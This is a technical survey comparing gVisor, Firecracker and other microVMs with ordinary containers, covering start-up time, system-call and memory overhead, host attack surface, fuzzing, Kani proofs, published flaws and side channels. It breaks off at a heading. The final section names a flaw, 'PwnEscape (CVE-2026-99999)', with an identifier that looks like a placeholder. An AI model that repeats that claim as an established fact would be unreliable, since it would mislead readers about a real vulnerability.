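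## What stronger isolation costs in speed and memory

A program that only calculates runs at close to full speed in gVisor or a microVM, because its instructions still run directly on the processor. *A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms* (van Rijn and Rellermeyer, 2021) reports nearly equal speeds for a prime-number test in containers, virtual machines, gVisor and Kata. Moebius and colleagues found the same in 2024 with a Fibonacci calculation.

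*Goldilocks Isolation* (Moore and Zenla, 2025) reports an exception. In its prime-number test on four virtual processors, Firecracker scored 184 events a second, half of Docker's 368, as if only two of the four processors were working. Moore and Zenla suspect a fault in the tool they used to run containers in Firecracker. Their figures need care anyway, because both work for Edera, which sells a competing system. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), a security comparison, does not treat Edera's performance figures as authoritative. Still, Moore and Zenla tested gVisor with its current default platform, Systrap, while the academic studies from 2019 to 2024 used ptrace or KVM.

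Programs also have to start, hold memory, make system calls and move data. gVisor and microVMs pay for these in different places:

| Cost | gVisor | MicroVM |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up time | Starting the Sentry and the Gofer | Starting the VMM and booting a guest kernel |
| Fixed memory | The Sentry's code and its records of files, sockets and processes | The guest kernel, its services and the VMM |
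| Time per system call | A detour to the Sentry on every call | Almost nothing, since the guest kernel answers within guest mode |
| File and network speed | The Sentry's own file and network code, plus host calls | A trip through the VMM for disk and network requests |
| Lost features | Whatever the Sentry doesn't implement | Whatever devices the VMM doesn't emulate |

### Start-up time

Firecracker's best-known figure, a start-up time of 125 milliseconds (ms), is the maximum its specification allows between the command that starts a configured microVM and the launch of the guest's first program. The limit assumes two virtual processors, 256 MiB of memory and a guest kernel tuned for Firecracker. It excludes the time needed to start the Firecracker process, typically 12 ms, and to load the customer's own program.

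Agache and colleagues tested start-up in 2020 by launching microVMs with minimal guest systems, one at a time and then 50 at once. According to an AWS summary of the results, booting took around 100 ms, or 150 ms including the requests that configure the machine. AWS (2019) had reported a creation rate of 150 microVMs per second on one host.

In their 2021 study, van Rijn and Rellermeyer dispute how AWS measured this. AWS stopped timing when the guest, running a patched kernel, wrote to a special device, which leaves out the time before the kernel starts and after that write. van Rijn and Rellermeyer instead timed 300 runs from process creation to exit. Firecracker took about 350 ms, longer than either Cloud Hypervisor or QEMU in its normal configuration. Shutdown accounted for only 1–2% of the time.

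AWS's method is a normal one for developers who want to speed up a boot. Bradford (2022) used a similar signal to tune Cloud Hypervisor, which took 166 ms before any tuning, and listed several other points at which to stop the clock, the last being the first answered web request. A customer cares most about that last point. Published times for Firecracker differ by a factor of almost 20, largely because the studies timed different things:

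| What the clock covered | Time |
|---|---|
| Start command to the guest's first program (Firecracker's limit) | 125 ms |
| Creation of the process to its exit (van Rijn and Rellermeyer) | About 350 ms |
| Request to a small Go function until its answer (Moebius and colleagues) | About 500 ms |
| Complete start of a container through containerd (Moore and Zenla) | 2,422 ms |

The hardware and guest systems differed too. Kata, with a VMM built for containers, took 1,913 ms in the last of these tests.

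gVisor has no kernel to boot, and its extra start-up time is surprisingly consistent. Young, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *The True Cost of Containing*, created and destroyed containers in 1.014 seconds with runc and 1.117 seconds with gVisor. The 2021 study measured about 100 ms for Docker's runtime and 190 ms for gVisor, and Moore and Zenla measured 572 and 684 ms. The totals vary widely, partly because Docker's own management process can add 250 ms, but gVisor added about a tenth of a second each time.

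Loading the program can take longer than starting the sandbox. When Moebius and colleagues launched 100 copies of a small Go function at once on a desktop computer, the average wait was 4.3 seconds with Firecracker, 6.5 with runc and 7.5 with gVisor. With Node.js, a far larger program, Firecracker took 5.9 seconds, runc 6.4 and gVisor 16.7. gVisor couldn't reuse the copy of Node.js in the host's page cache, as ordinary containers do, and it handled every file operation and system call during the launch more slowly.

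An extra tenth of a second matters more in a short job than in a long one. *Sandlock* (2026), which proposes a lighter sandbox for AI agents, argues that containers and microVMs have too much setup overhead for a 50 ms Python run. An extra 100 ms would triple the length of that run, but nobody would notice it in a ten-minute build.

Operators can reduce the wait by keeping booted machines ready or restoring snapshots, but spare machines occupy memory. *How we got microVMs booting in under a second* (Hasko-Nagy, 2026) describes how Depot, which runs software builds for customers, keeps no spares and boots Ubuntu guests in Cloud Hypervisor on physical servers only when a build request arrives. This is a company's account of its own system, but it shows that a fairly complete guest can start quickly enough for many uses.

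### Time per system call

Suppose that gVisor adds 1 microsecond to each system call. A program that makes 1,000 calls in a second of work then needs

1,000 × 0.000001 s = 0.001 s

of extra processor time, or 0.1% of a processor-second. A program that makes 500,000 calls needs

500,000 × 0.000001 s = 0.5 s,

or 50%. If the second program already kept its processor busy, it now takes 1.5 seconds to do what it did in one, so it gets through a third less work. If it spent much of that second waiting for a network, it might finish no later than before.

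No single percentage can therefore describe gVisor's overhead. The sandbox adds the same time to each call but slows one program 500 times as much as the other, so a benchmark result such as 10% depends as much on the tested program as on gVisor.

The cost per call isn't constant either. Young and colleagues built three versions of gettimeofday, the call that asks for the time, into gVisor. In one, the Sentry answered alone. In another it made a call to the host, and in the third it asked the Gofer for help. They timed each version over 100 million runs, against 0.29 microseconds for the same call under runc. Applying the differences to the two programs above gives:

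| How gVisor handled the call in 2019 | Time per call | Added time for 1,000 calls | Added time for 500,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry alone, KVM platform | 0.63 µs | 0.3 ms | 0.2 s |
| Sentry and host, KVM platform | 5.96 µs | 5.7 ms | 2.8 s |
| Sentry and Gofer, KVM platform | 45.5 µs | 45 ms | 22.6 s |
| Sentry alone, ptrace platform | 9.23 µs | 8.9 ms | 4.5 s |

Host calls are slow on the KVM platform because the Sentry has to leave guest mode to make them. Calls through the Gofer are even slower because the request has to travel to another process and back. These numbers are out of date, since they predate Systrap and directfs, but call times still vary because only some calls still need the host.

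Engineers at Ant Group, a Chinese payments company, examined why even the route with the least overhead still has some. According to their account, published by gVisor (2021), a call on a KVM-based platform must switch page tables twice each time control passes between the program and the Sentry. The Sentry also has to resume the Go routine that represents the calling thread, whereas Linux only switches to a stack it keeps ready for each thread. The engineers concluded that better code could reduce this overhead but not remove it.

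The overhead didn't matter much for most of Ant's applications. Most made fewer than 200,000 system calls per second, and at least a quarter had an overhead below 3%, according to gVisor's source text for the same post. If each call took an extra microsecond, a 3% overhead would correspond to 30,000 calls per second. Ant had also tuned gVisor for its most important applications, some of which ran faster than under runc, so a new user shouldn't expect the same results at first.

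Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory, is close to the worst case for gVisor. It reads a short request from a connection, looks up a value and writes the answer back, so it does little work between system calls. The blog post *a tour of the gvisor front* reports that a stream of minimal Redis requests took 12.4 times as long under gVisor, while computing a SHA-256 checksum of a file took 1.41 times as long. The post is unsigned and undated, so the exact ratios deserve little weight, but gVisor's *Performance Guide* describes the same pattern and predicts that Redis will remain a difficult case.

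MicroVMs avoid this overhead because a system call inside the guest doesn't cause a VM exit. In Moore and Zenla's tests, Kata and Firecracker created processes with fork more than three times as fast as Docker did. Virtualization alone can't make a kernel faster, so the guest kernels probably had fewer features or fewer protections against processor flaws switched on. The result still supports the narrower point that microVMs add no detour to ordinary system calls.

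### File and network speed

The *Performance Guide* separates two sources of delay. Structural costs follow from gVisor's design, such as the extra step through the Sentry. Implementation costs arise because Linux's developers have spent decades optimizing code that gVisor's developers had to write anew. Only implementation costs can disappear with more work, and the guide attributes most of the network slowdown to them. Its graphs are of little use for judging current speed because most still show the ptrace platform.

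In 2019, Young and colleagues found that gVisor downloaded a 1 MB file about as fast as an ordinary container. For a 1 GB file, it reached only 34% of the container's speed on the KVM platform and, for reasons they couldn't explain, 54% on ptrace. Two years later, van Rijn and Rellermeyer compared more designs on a server with two AMD processors and 256 GiB of memory. Without isolation, the machine moved 37.3 gigabits per second. Docker lost about 10% of that, and virtual machines lost around 25% because packets had to pass through an emulated network card. gVisor was much slower than both, and its 90th-percentile response time was three to four times that of the other systems.

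gVisor was also slow in later web-serving tests, but results for virtual machines were mixed. Moebius and colleagues found a Firecracker guest slightly faster than an ordinary container at serving a 50 MiB file, which surprised them. gVisor served about 180 MiB per second, the slowest result in the test, and couldn't handle more than 512 requests at once. In Moore and Zenla's test of the nginx web server, gVisor still took nearly 15 times as long as Docker even with Systrap, while Kata's time was close to Docker's. But in *Shielded but Lightweight* (2026), a study of containers that use Arm's memory-encryption features, Kata had the lowest nginx throughput at almost every file size.

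Such conflicts are common because a virtual machine's speed depends on much more than its design. The review *Docker Containers vs. Virtual Machines* (2026) lists the disk driver, cache mode, network mode and processor assignment among the settings that change results. It recommends testing on identical hardware with equal processor and memory limits, and recording every software version.

Opening files was gVisor's greatest weakness in 2019. In gVisor, opening and closing a file stored outside the sandbox took 518 microseconds, 216 times as long as the 2.4 microseconds in an ordinary container. At that rate, a program that opens 10,000 small files would have spent more than 5 seconds opening and closing them, instead of 0.02 seconds. The delay also slowed Python programs, which usually took two to four times as long to import a module. Files that the Sentry kept in its own memory took 28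 microseconds to open. Once a file was open, reads of about 1 MB at a time were competitive with an ordinary container's, because the fixed overhead of each call was small next to the time spent copying data.

The 2021 study traced part of the problem to 9P, a protocol for sharing files over a network. Both the Gofer and Kata used it, and at best they reached half the disk speed of the other systems. 9P treats the two sides as separate computers, although a sandbox and its host share the same memory. A newer way to share files, virtio-fs, takes advantage of that shared memory. When the researchers switched Kata to virtio-fs, its disk speed matched QEMU's. gVisor addressed the problem with directfs.

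The best available test of both systems after these changes is a build of the Linux kernel, which starts many processes and opens many files. Moore and Zenla report that Edera finished 5% slower than Docker, "59% faster" than gVisor and "52% faster" than Kata. If "faster" refers to speed, gVisor took 1.7 times as long as Docker and Kata took 1.6 times as long. If it refers to the reduction in build time, the figures are 2.6 and 2.2. Even the lower figures are a substantial slowdown for a service that builds software all day, and they show that a microVM's fast system calls don't guarantee fast builds. Moore and Zenla work for Edera, so an independent repetition would be valuable.

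Firecracker's disk access was slow. In the 2020 tests, it handled about 13,000 4 kB operations per second on hardware capable of more than 340,000 reads. At the time, Firecracker processed disk requests one after another, while a modern solid-state drive reaches full speed only with many requests in progress. AWS expected to improve throughput considerably but not to match direct disk access. The limit would slow a busy database but hardly matter for a function that reads little from disk.

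### Memory and density

AWS gives Firecracker's memory overhead as about 3 MB per microVM, compared with 13 MB for Cloud Hypervisor and 131 MB for QEMU. Amazon's example server with 384 GB could hold 3,072 functions of 128 MB if virtualization took no memory. Each VMM's overhead lowers that number:

| VMM | Memory per function | Functions per server |
|---|---|---|
| Firecracker | 128 + 3 MB | 3,001 |
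| Cloud Hypervisor | 128 + 13 MB | 2,788 |
| QEMU | 128 + 131 MB | 1,518 |

QEMU would halve the number of customers on the server. The same 131 MB would be less than 1% of the memory of a 16 GB virtual machine, so a small VMM matters most for small workloads.

The 3 MB, like the 5 MiB limit in Firecracker's specification, covers only the VMM. The guest kernel and its services take their memory from the 128 MB meant for the customer's function. Moebius and colleagues measured total memory use by starting more and more idle copies of a Go function and tracking the drop in the host's free memory. Each copy took 3.9 MiB with runc, 24.7 MiB with gVisor and about twice that with Firecracker. If all 64 GiB of their test machine's memory had been available, it could have held roughly 16,800 idle containers, 2,650 gVisor sandboxes or 1,300 microVMs.

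The ordinary containers did so well partly because they shared one copy of the program in the host's page cache. Each guest kernel keeps its own cache, so 1,000 microVMs may hold 1,000 copies of the same library. Linux can save memory by merging identical pages, but van Rijn and Rellermeyer warn that this weakens isolation between tenants. Researchers have used merged pages to attack encryption in a neighbouring virtual machine.

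MicroVMs can also hold host memory that their programs no longer need. The host kernel can give memory freed by an ordinary process to another process, but when a program in a microVM frees memory, the guest kernel keeps it for later and the host can't detect that the pages are free. If twenty microVMs each run a build that needs 6 GB for one minute and then idles at 500 MB, they could end up holding 120 GB on the host while using only 10 GB.

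The usual remedy is a balloon, a driver in the guest that claims free pages so that the host can reuse them. Agache and colleagues listed ballooning as future work in 2020, and Firecracker added it later. It needs a cooperative guest and something on the host to control when the balloon inflates. Hocus' developers, who were building a service for programming environments, explain in *Why We Replaced Firecracker with QEMU* that they gave up on Firecracker after weeks of testing because it lacked the dynamic memory management that long-lived workloads need. AWS's functions are mostly short-lived, and closing a microVM returns all its memory at once.

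gVisor needs no balloon, because it can return memory to the host as an ordinary process does. The Sentry's own share consists of a fixed part plus an amount that grows with the number of open files and sockets.

gVisor and microVMs both make new memory slower to obtain. The host has to supply each page and set up a second translation for it, in KVM's tables for a microVM and through the Sentry for gVisor. In Moebius and colleagues' test, allocating 50 MiB and writing to every page took about 40 ms with gVisor or Firecracker, and less than half that with runc. After those first writes, the memory was as fast as any other, and multiplying large matrices took about the same time in every sandbox.

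One advantage of a microVM keeping its memory is that load from its neighbours slows it down less. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) measured how much a program slows down while seven others on the same host put the memory system under load. Programs under runc and gVisor slowed down because they competed for the same locks in the host kernel. Firecracker was slow just after boot, while the host was supplying its first pages, but its neighbours didn't affect it later because the guest kernel reused memory it already held.

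AWS has also succeeded in allocating customers more memory and processor time than a server has. It tested Firecracker at up to 20 times the server's real capacity without problems and ran it at up to 10 times in production. This would work far less well for guests that run for days and gradually use all the memory allocated to them.

### Hardware, GPUs and missing features

An operator can run microVMs on a rented virtual machine only if the provider allows nested virtualization, meaning virtual machines inside virtual machines. Nesting is slow because the processor sends every VM exit to the outermost hypervisor, which belongs to the provider. That hypervisor must then resume the rented machine's kernel so that KVM there can handle the exit. One exit from the microVM can therefore cause several more. gVisor's KVM platform has the same weakness, but its Systrap platform doesn't.

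The alternative is to rent a whole physical server. AWS's launch figure for Firecracker and Depot's boot times both came from physical servers. Moore and Zenla put the price at more than $4 an hour on AWS in 2025, against less than one cent for the smallest virtual machine. A physical server can hold many sandboxes, though, so the price of each depends on how many share it. At $4 an hour for the server, an operator running 1,000 microVMs would pay 0.4 cents an hour for each, while one running only five would pay 80 cents. Small operators can instead rent ready-made microVMs from a service such as AWS's Lambda MicroVMs, where Amazon manages the servers.

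The designs differ more in how they access GPUs. Ordinary containers and gVisor both use the host's GPU driver, though gVisor relays commands to it. A virtual machine normally needs passthrough, in which the VMM assigns the whole GPU to one guest, which runs the driver itself.

Passthrough conflicts with the low overhead of microVMs. A device that reads and writes guest memory on its own generally can't wait for the host to supply a missing page, so the host has to set aside all the guest's memory in advance and can't promise it to other guests. Firecracker launched without passthrough, but Cloud Hypervisor supports it. Fly.io, a cloud company whose machines start in milliseconds, ran into the same conflict. In a February 2025 post that sysdesign-wiki quotes, the company wrote that it could have accepted QEMU's security, but that the set-up Nvidia supports best would have made its machines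 start too slowly.

Keeping the software small also means leaving out other features. In the 2021 study, Firecracker had 7 emulated devices, Cloud Hypervisor had 16 and QEMU had more than 40. Cloud Hypervisor's larger set let it add processors to a running machine, or memory in steps of 128 MiB. QEMU also has a stripped-down microVM mode, and Ubuntu's *QEMU microvm* lists the features it lacks, including the emulation of old network cards and foreign processors and some forms of live migration, which moves a running machine to another host. Removing features doesn't always make a machine faster. In the version that van Rijn and Rellermeyer tested, QEMU's microVM mode booted more slowly than its normal mode.

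Some losses show up only in daily use. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a microVM sandbox for AI coding agents on Macs, ran 23 tests of what users can do in five such sandboxes. Even the two best, SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes, each passed only 19, while SmolVM, Microsandbox and Shuru each passed 12. SideKernel's developers chose the tests, however, and some of the products serve other purposes. Shuru isolates only the tools that an agent on the Mac calls, and SmolVM and Microsandbox are mainly for developers who control sandboxes from their own programs.

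## How far each design can be trusted

gVisor and microVMs use more time and memory than ordinary containers but should allow fewer escapes. Nobody can measure the difference directly, because known escapes from either are rare and attackers who manage one have good reason to keep quiet. The available evidence is therefore indirect, and some of it seems to show that ordinary containers are safer.

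### The three trusted computing bases

Every design has to trust the processor, its firmware and the tools that launch the sandbox. The designs differ in the software that stands between untrusted code and the host:

| | Container | gVisor sandbox | Firecracker microVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What untrusted code reaches first | The host kernel, through every system call the filter allows | The Sentry, plus the host kernel code that catches system calls and page faults | The guest kernel, plus the parts of KVM that handle some VM exits |
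| What it reaches after taking over the first kernel | The whole host | The host kernel, through the calls that the Sentry's filter allows | Firecracker's device code and more of KVM |
| What it reaches after a second compromise | Nothing further | The whole host | From Firecracker, the host kernel through the calls its filter allows; from KVM, the whole host |

The host kernel appears in all three columns, and *Locked In, Leaked Out* also notes that containers, gVisor and Firecracker all depend on the host's operating system. gVisor and Firecracker expose less of the host kernel to an attacker's input, and they put other software in front of most of it.

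Amazon assumes that an attacker already controls the guest kernel, so Firecracker excludes it from the trusted computing base that protects the host. A guest can therefore run an old kernel with known flaws without endangering other tenants. gVisor's developers also plan for the Sentry to fail, but the Sentry is one of only two barriers, so a flaw in it matters more to the host than a flaw in a Firecracker guest's kernel.

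Suppose an attacker has a chance p of taking over the Sentry and a chance q of then exploiting the host kernel through the Sentry's filter. If the two are independent, the chance of escaping this way is pq, so 10% and 10% give 1%. But the workload also reaches a little host code directly, such as the code that catches its system calls. If r is the chance of a usable flaw there, the total chance of escape is

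1 − (1 − r)(1 − pq).

With r at 1%, the total is about 2%. These figures are illustrative, but they show that a small amount of directly exposed code can add as much risk as the route through both barriers. The same reasoning applies to Firecracker, where KVM is the exposed code.

### Counting the host code that runs

Two research groups tried to measure exposure by recording which parts of the host kernel each design uses. Anjali and colleagues used lcov, a tool that reports which lines of source code run and how often. They ran four small workloads (calculation, networking, memory and files) for ten minutes each and left out code that ran just as often on an idle machine. The kernel had 806,318 lines in total:

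| Design | Lines of host kernel code run | Share of the kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Linux without a sandbox | 63,163 | 7.8% |
| Firecracker | 77,392 | 9.6% |
| Container | 90,595 | 11.2% |
| gVisor (KVM platform) | 91,161 | 11.3% |

gVisor has its own kernel, yet it ran slightly more host code than a container did. Firecracker ran about 15% less than a container but still more than Linux with no sandbox at all. Much of the extra code was in functions that containers also use, in branches that containers don't take. Even gVisor's separate network stack made little difference to the line count, because the host still has to check and forward each packet.

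van Rijn and Rellermeyer used ftrace, which records calls to kernel functions. They started from a measure called the horizontal attack profile, which multiplies the amount of host code that runs by the density of bugs in it. Since all the code came from Linux, they replaced bug density with an estimate of how likely attackers are to exploit each function. Their workloads covered calculation, memory, disk and network use, and they also traced each sandbox as it started, ran for a minute and shut down.

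In van Rijn and Rellermeyer's 2021 study, Firecracker called host kernel functions more than any other design. gVisor and Kata, which the researchers call "secure containers", also called them more than ordinary containers did. OSv, a minimal operating system that runs a single program in a virtual machine, called them least, and ordinary containers called them only slightly more. The researchers concluded that any security advantage of secure containers must come from defence in depth, meaning the extra barriers an attacker has to break.

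The two studies disagree about Firecracker. It used less host code than containers in one and the most of any system tested in the other, but the studies counted different things, in different versions and under different workloads. Cloud Hypervisor's result also raises doubts about the measure. Its design is close to Firecracker's, but it called very few host functions, which the researchers suggest is because it was unfinished at the time. If so, a low count can result from missing features rather than better isolation.

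### Code that an attacker can steer

These counts would rank the designs by safety only if an attacker could control all the code that runs for a workload. Memory allocation shows why that isn't so. When a program in a container asks for memory, the host kernel processes the size, address and options that the program chose. In gVisor, the Sentry handles the request and gets memory from the host in 16 MB blocks. A program that allocates 1 GB in thousands of small pieces causes only

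1,024 MB ÷ 16 MB = 64

requests to the host, all in a form that the Sentry's code determines.

In the 2020 memory test, the kernel's main function for memory work ran more than a million times for the container, 5,382 times for gVisor and 3,741 times for Firecracker. A line count counts this function the same way for all three, because it records only whether a line ran, not how often it ran or who chose the input.

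The traces also miss kernel code that a hostile program could reach but the benchmarks never use. None of the workloads needed an encryption socket, so the module behind Copy Fail would have added nothing to the container's score, even though a program in a default Docker container could have opened such a socket at the time. In gVisor with default networking, the same request would not have got past the Sentry. Tracing therefore overstates what an attacker can do through gVisor or Firecracker and understates what an attacker can do from a container.

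Both groups recognised some of these limits. Anjali and colleagues call coverage from small benchmarks only a hint about security, and van Rijn and Rellermeyer say that their score does not capture defence in depth.

The traces are better evidence about KVM. During the calculation test, Firecracker ran about 6,100 lines of KVM code for x86 processors, gVisor ran about 3,500 and the container ran 16. A guest can influence this code because it can choose when to cause many of the VM exits and what the processor's registers contain at the time. A KVM flaw can therefore endanger a microVM host even if an ordinary container could not reach it.

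The system calls that each filter permits give a more useful upper limit, at least for the route through the Sentry or Firecracker. *AI Code Sandboxes* compared these permissions with the host calls it observed in two tests, one that only printed text and one that loaded Python's data-analysis libraries:

| Design | Different host calls, printing text | Different host calls, data analysis | Calls permitted |
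|---|---|---|---|
| Firecracker | 13 | 13 | 55 |
| gVisor | 33 | 41 | 84 |
| Container | 57 | 62 | 361 with Docker's default filter |

Firecracker made the same 13 kinds of call in both tests, which suggests that the workload had little effect on which calls it made. An attacker who took over the process could use all 55 kinds. Both lists have grown since 2020, so a judgement about either design can go out of date as developers add features.

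### Memory-safe languages

According to the gVisor project, writing gVisor in Go protects it against memory errors, the largest class of vulnerabilities in a typical virtual machine with a Linux guest kernel. This comparison somewhat overstates gVisor's advantage, because a memory error in a guest kernel doesn't by itself expose the host. Go's protection also doesn't cover the host kernel and KVM, which are mostly written in C.

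Rust did not prevent every memory error in Firecracker. OSV's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) describes a flaw that let a guest make Firecracker write outside the memory it was supposed to use. An attacker with root in the guest could trigger it by changing a virtio queue's settings after activating the device. This could cause a crash or potentially let the attacker run code on the host. The flaw has a severity of 8.7 out of 10 and affects only version 1.13.0 and later. It is in the code for connecting virtio devices over a PCI bus, which the first versions of Firecracker didn't have.

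Running code on the host is harder than you would expect from the severity score. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-5747*, this requires special conditions, such as a custom guest kernel or certain snapshot settings. In April 2026, GCVE (2026), a public database of flaws, listed no exploitation of the flaw. If the operator had used the jailer, an attacker who succeeded would still be inside the jail.

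The jailer also had a flaw that year, CVE-2026-1386, which let an attacker use a symbolic link to overwrite files on the host. No language's memory checks would catch this, because the program wrote valid data to the wrong file. Two recent gVisor flaws were also mistakes in logic. The Sentry's network stack used weak random numbers, so an outsider could work out a local network address and an identifier that stays the same until the next restart.

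### Fuzzing

A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes and other signs of bugs. When it tests a kernel, the inputs are sequences of system calls. Syzkaller, the best-known kernel fuzzer, runs continuously against gVisor, and the results are on a public website.

*G-Fuzz* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a fuzzer built specifically for gVisor. It is designed to test chosen parts of the code, such as a recent fix, without waiting for a general fuzzer to reach them. G-Fuzz first works out which code can lead to the target and how many steps away each piece is. An existing tool took more than 16 hours on average to calculate these distances for gVisor, mainly because it also measured code that could never reach the target. G-Fuzz then infers which system calls are relevant. As it runs, it favours inputs that get closer to the target, and it switches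 to exploring new paths when it stops making progress.

G-Fuzz, a fuzzer built for gVisor, outperformed Syzkaller on 58 of 59 targets and reached five that Syzkaller never reached. Ant Group used it to find several vulnerabilities in its own modified version of gVisor. The public version may not share those flaws, and fuzzing can't show how many flaws remain in either. Still, people outside Google have searched gVisor closely for vulnerabilities.

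Much less is public about Firecracker. *AI Code Sandboxes* found no fuzzer in its source code, only a build option that makes its behaviour predictable enough for an external fuzzer. Yet the blog of Kani, a proof tool that AWS developed, lists fuzzing among Firecracker's defences (Kani, 2022). AWS presumably fuzzes Firecracker in private, and outsiders cannot judge how thoroughly.

A fuzzer also has to be run to find bugs. Cloud Hypervisor's developers wrote fuzzing programs for 18 of its components, including the virtual disk, but their automated checks only compiled these programs after each change and never ran them. In 2026, a member of the security team at Qubes OS, a desktop operating system that isolates programs in virtual machines, reviewed the code by hand and found a memory error in the virtual disk that could lead to a full escape.

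*AI Code Sandboxes* traced five recent serious flaws, three in gVisor and two in Cloud Hypervisor, and found no sign that a fuzzer had discovered any of them. But this sample leaves out bugs that fuzzers caught early and developers fixed without requesting a CVE. Fuzzers are also poor at detecting mistakes that cause no crash, such as weak random numbers.

### Machine-checked properties

Firecracker's developers use Kani to prove that parts of its code behave correctly for every possible input. One simple example is a function that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, in the code that limits each guest's disk and network use. An ordinary test would try a few pairs of numbers, whereas Kani treats both numbers as unknowns. It turns the code and the claim that it is correct into a logical formula, then has a solver look for any pair that makes the claim false.

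*Kani* (Delmas, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it can be to verify even a few lines of code. Its example is a function that replaces the pair (a, b) with (b, a mod b) until b is zero. For 64-bit numbers this takes at most 93 repetitions, so the Kani verifier can write them all out for a solver to check, but the solver had not finished after an hour.

The researchers then proved that each step keeps the pair's common divisors the same, and that b always gets smaller because a mod b < b. The proof covers any number of repetitions and took 0.54 seconds. But the solver couldn't confirm that the result divides both numbers, so the function is guaranteed only to return a result greater than zero.

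Other proofs deal with input from a hostile guest. Kani's developers proved in 2022 that Firecracker's virtual disk follows one rule of the virtio standard for any request a guest might send. AWS's *How Open Source Projects are Using Kani to Write Better Software* reports six bugs that Kani helped find in Firecracker, none of which let a guest escape. Five were in the rate limiter, and the worst let a guest exceed its bandwidth limit by up to 0.01%. The sixth let a guest place a virtio queue partly over the addresses reserved for devices, which crashed Firecracker as the guest booted.

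These proofs now run on every change to Firecracker's code, which makes it harder for developers to reintroduce an old mistake. But Kani checks only one function or small group of functions at a time, and the result depends on assumptions the developer writes. An assumption that can never be true makes any proof succeed. The 2026 memory error was also in virtio code, and it got into a release even though engineers had been proving properties of other virtio code since at least 2023.

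### Published flaws and the effort to find them

*AI Code Sandboxes* also counted the flaws published between May 2024 and May 2026:

| Software | Published flaws | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Firecracker | 2 | One possible escape, one way to overwrite host files |
| gVisor | 3 | Two leaks of information, one flaw confined to the sandbox |
| Cloud Hypervisor | 2 | One possible escape, one leak |
| runc | 4 | Four escapes, one of them limited |
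| libkrun, a small VMM | 0 | None |
| Linux kernel | About 3,500 | Mostly unclassified |

The ratio of Linux's 3,500 CVEs to Firecracker's 2 doesn't measure how much safer Firecracker is, because the kernel's developers assign a CVE to almost every bug fix, while the other projects reserve them for recognised security flaws. Firecracker also depends on the host kernel, and its count leaves out any flaw in KVM.

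gVisor's record has no escapes in these two years. The only one in its history dates from 2018, when a gap in a system-call filter let a sandbox rename files on the host. gVisor's developers had also released fixes for the three recent flaws between 370 and 458 days before the CVEs appeared. Operators who kept up with releases had little to fear from publication, but anyone who watched only for CVEs ran vulnerable versions for more than a year.

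A short list of known flaws can mean that software has few flaws or that few people have looked. If a program has N flaws and searchers have found a fraction s of them, the list contains N × s. A list of two could come from a program with 4 flaws and a thorough search:

4 × 50% = 2.

It could equally come from 200 flaws and hardly any search:

200 × 1% = 2.

A design may have few published flaws because it is secure or because few people have looked for them. libkrun has none, but it also has no public fuzzer, and *AI Code Sandboxes* found no academic study of its security, so its record is almost no evidence that it is secure. gVisor's record is more informative because it has been publicly fuzzed and studied by outside researchers, including the academics in Israel who found its weak random numbers.

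Firecracker falls in between. Its record has three flaws from before 2021, none for the next five years, and then two in 2026. New features explain part of the increase, since one of the two was in the newer PCI code. Better searching may also explain some of it.

It's also hard to tell from a project's record which version a particular service runs. Firecracker's developers announced the PCI flaw and released a fix on the same day. More than six weeks later, E2B, a company whose open-source platform runs AI agents' code in Firecracker, still gave customers who host the platform themselves an older Firecracker build by default. *AI Code Sandboxes* couldn't determine which version E2B's own cloud service used.

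### Leaks through shared hardware

A sandbox can leak information about its host even if no program escapes. *AI Code Sandboxes* ran 28 checks for host details that a program could simply read. Firecracker revealed none, and gVisor revealed two: the host's total memory and its BIOS product name. The container product revealed ten, including the host's disk serial numbers, but it ran its containers in privileged mode, which may have added to the total. These details help an attacker recognise a machine or plan an exploit, but they don't expose another tenant's data.

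Side channels are harder to close because they come from the hardware that tenants share. *Dynamic Frequency-Based Fingerprinting Attacks against Modern Sandbox Environments* (Roy Dipta, Tiemann and colleagues, 2024) shows how to identify programs from the processor's clock speed. A modern processor changes speed with its workload, and Linux lets ordinary programs read each core's current speed, updated about every 10 milliseconds. Each container image produces a characteristic pattern of speeds as it starts and runs. The researchers recorded these patterns for a list of Docker images and matched new recordings against them.

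The method identified ordinary Docker containers with up to 84.5% accuracy. It was more than 70% accurate against gVisor, Firecracker and two technologies that encrypt a workload's memory, and it took less than 40 seconds. It distinguished versions of the same image about 81% of the time.

A tenant in a neighbouring gVisor or Firecracker sandbox couldn't carry out this form of the attack, because programs inside either sandbox can't read the processor's speed. To test these two designs, the researchers gave their attacker an ordinary user account on the host, like one a cloud provider's employee might have. Docker exposes the speed readings by default, so a tenant in a Docker container could carry out the attack. The attack recognises only images on the attacker's list, and it shows which program is running rather than the data inside it. That could still help an attacker choose an exploit,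 for example by revealing which database a victim uses.

Other side channels can expose the data itself and need no access to the host. Spectre and a related group of flaws called MDS come from the way processors work ahead and keep temporary copies of data. Weissman and colleagues wrote demonstration attacks of both kinds for two versions of Firecracker. gVisor's security model does not cover such attacks.

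Operators have to combine several defences. Updates to the host kernel and the processor's internal software block many known attacks but often reduce speed. Turning off hyperthreading, or never letting two tenants use the same core at once, stops one tenant from spying on another through the parts of a core that two threads share. Leaving page merging off closes another channel. Roy Dipta and colleagues propose adding noise to disguise the pattern in frequency readings. Operators can also keep especially sensitive tenants on separate physical machines so that they don't share a processor with others, but any spare capacity on those machines then goes unused.

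## How virtual-machine isolation fails

Firecracker's short list of published flaws leaves out those in the Linux kernel underneath it. In October 2026, details emerged of PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999), a flaw in Linux's networking code that let programs in virtual machines, including Firecracker's, read host memory.

A guest can send input to three bodies of code on a Linux host: the VMM, KVM, and the ordinary kernel code that handles the guest's packets and disk data. The location of a flaw determines what an attacker takes over first and whether a smaller VMM would have helped:

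| Where the flaw lies | What the attacker reaches first | What a smaller VMM changes |
|---|---|---|
| The VMM's emulated devices | The VMM's process, which the operator can confine | Removes every flaw in the devices it leaves out |
| KVM | The host kernel | Very little, since every VMM on the host uses the same KVM |
| Other host-kernel code that handles a guest's data | The host kernel | Removes some routes into the kernel but keeps the network and disk |

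### Emulated devices

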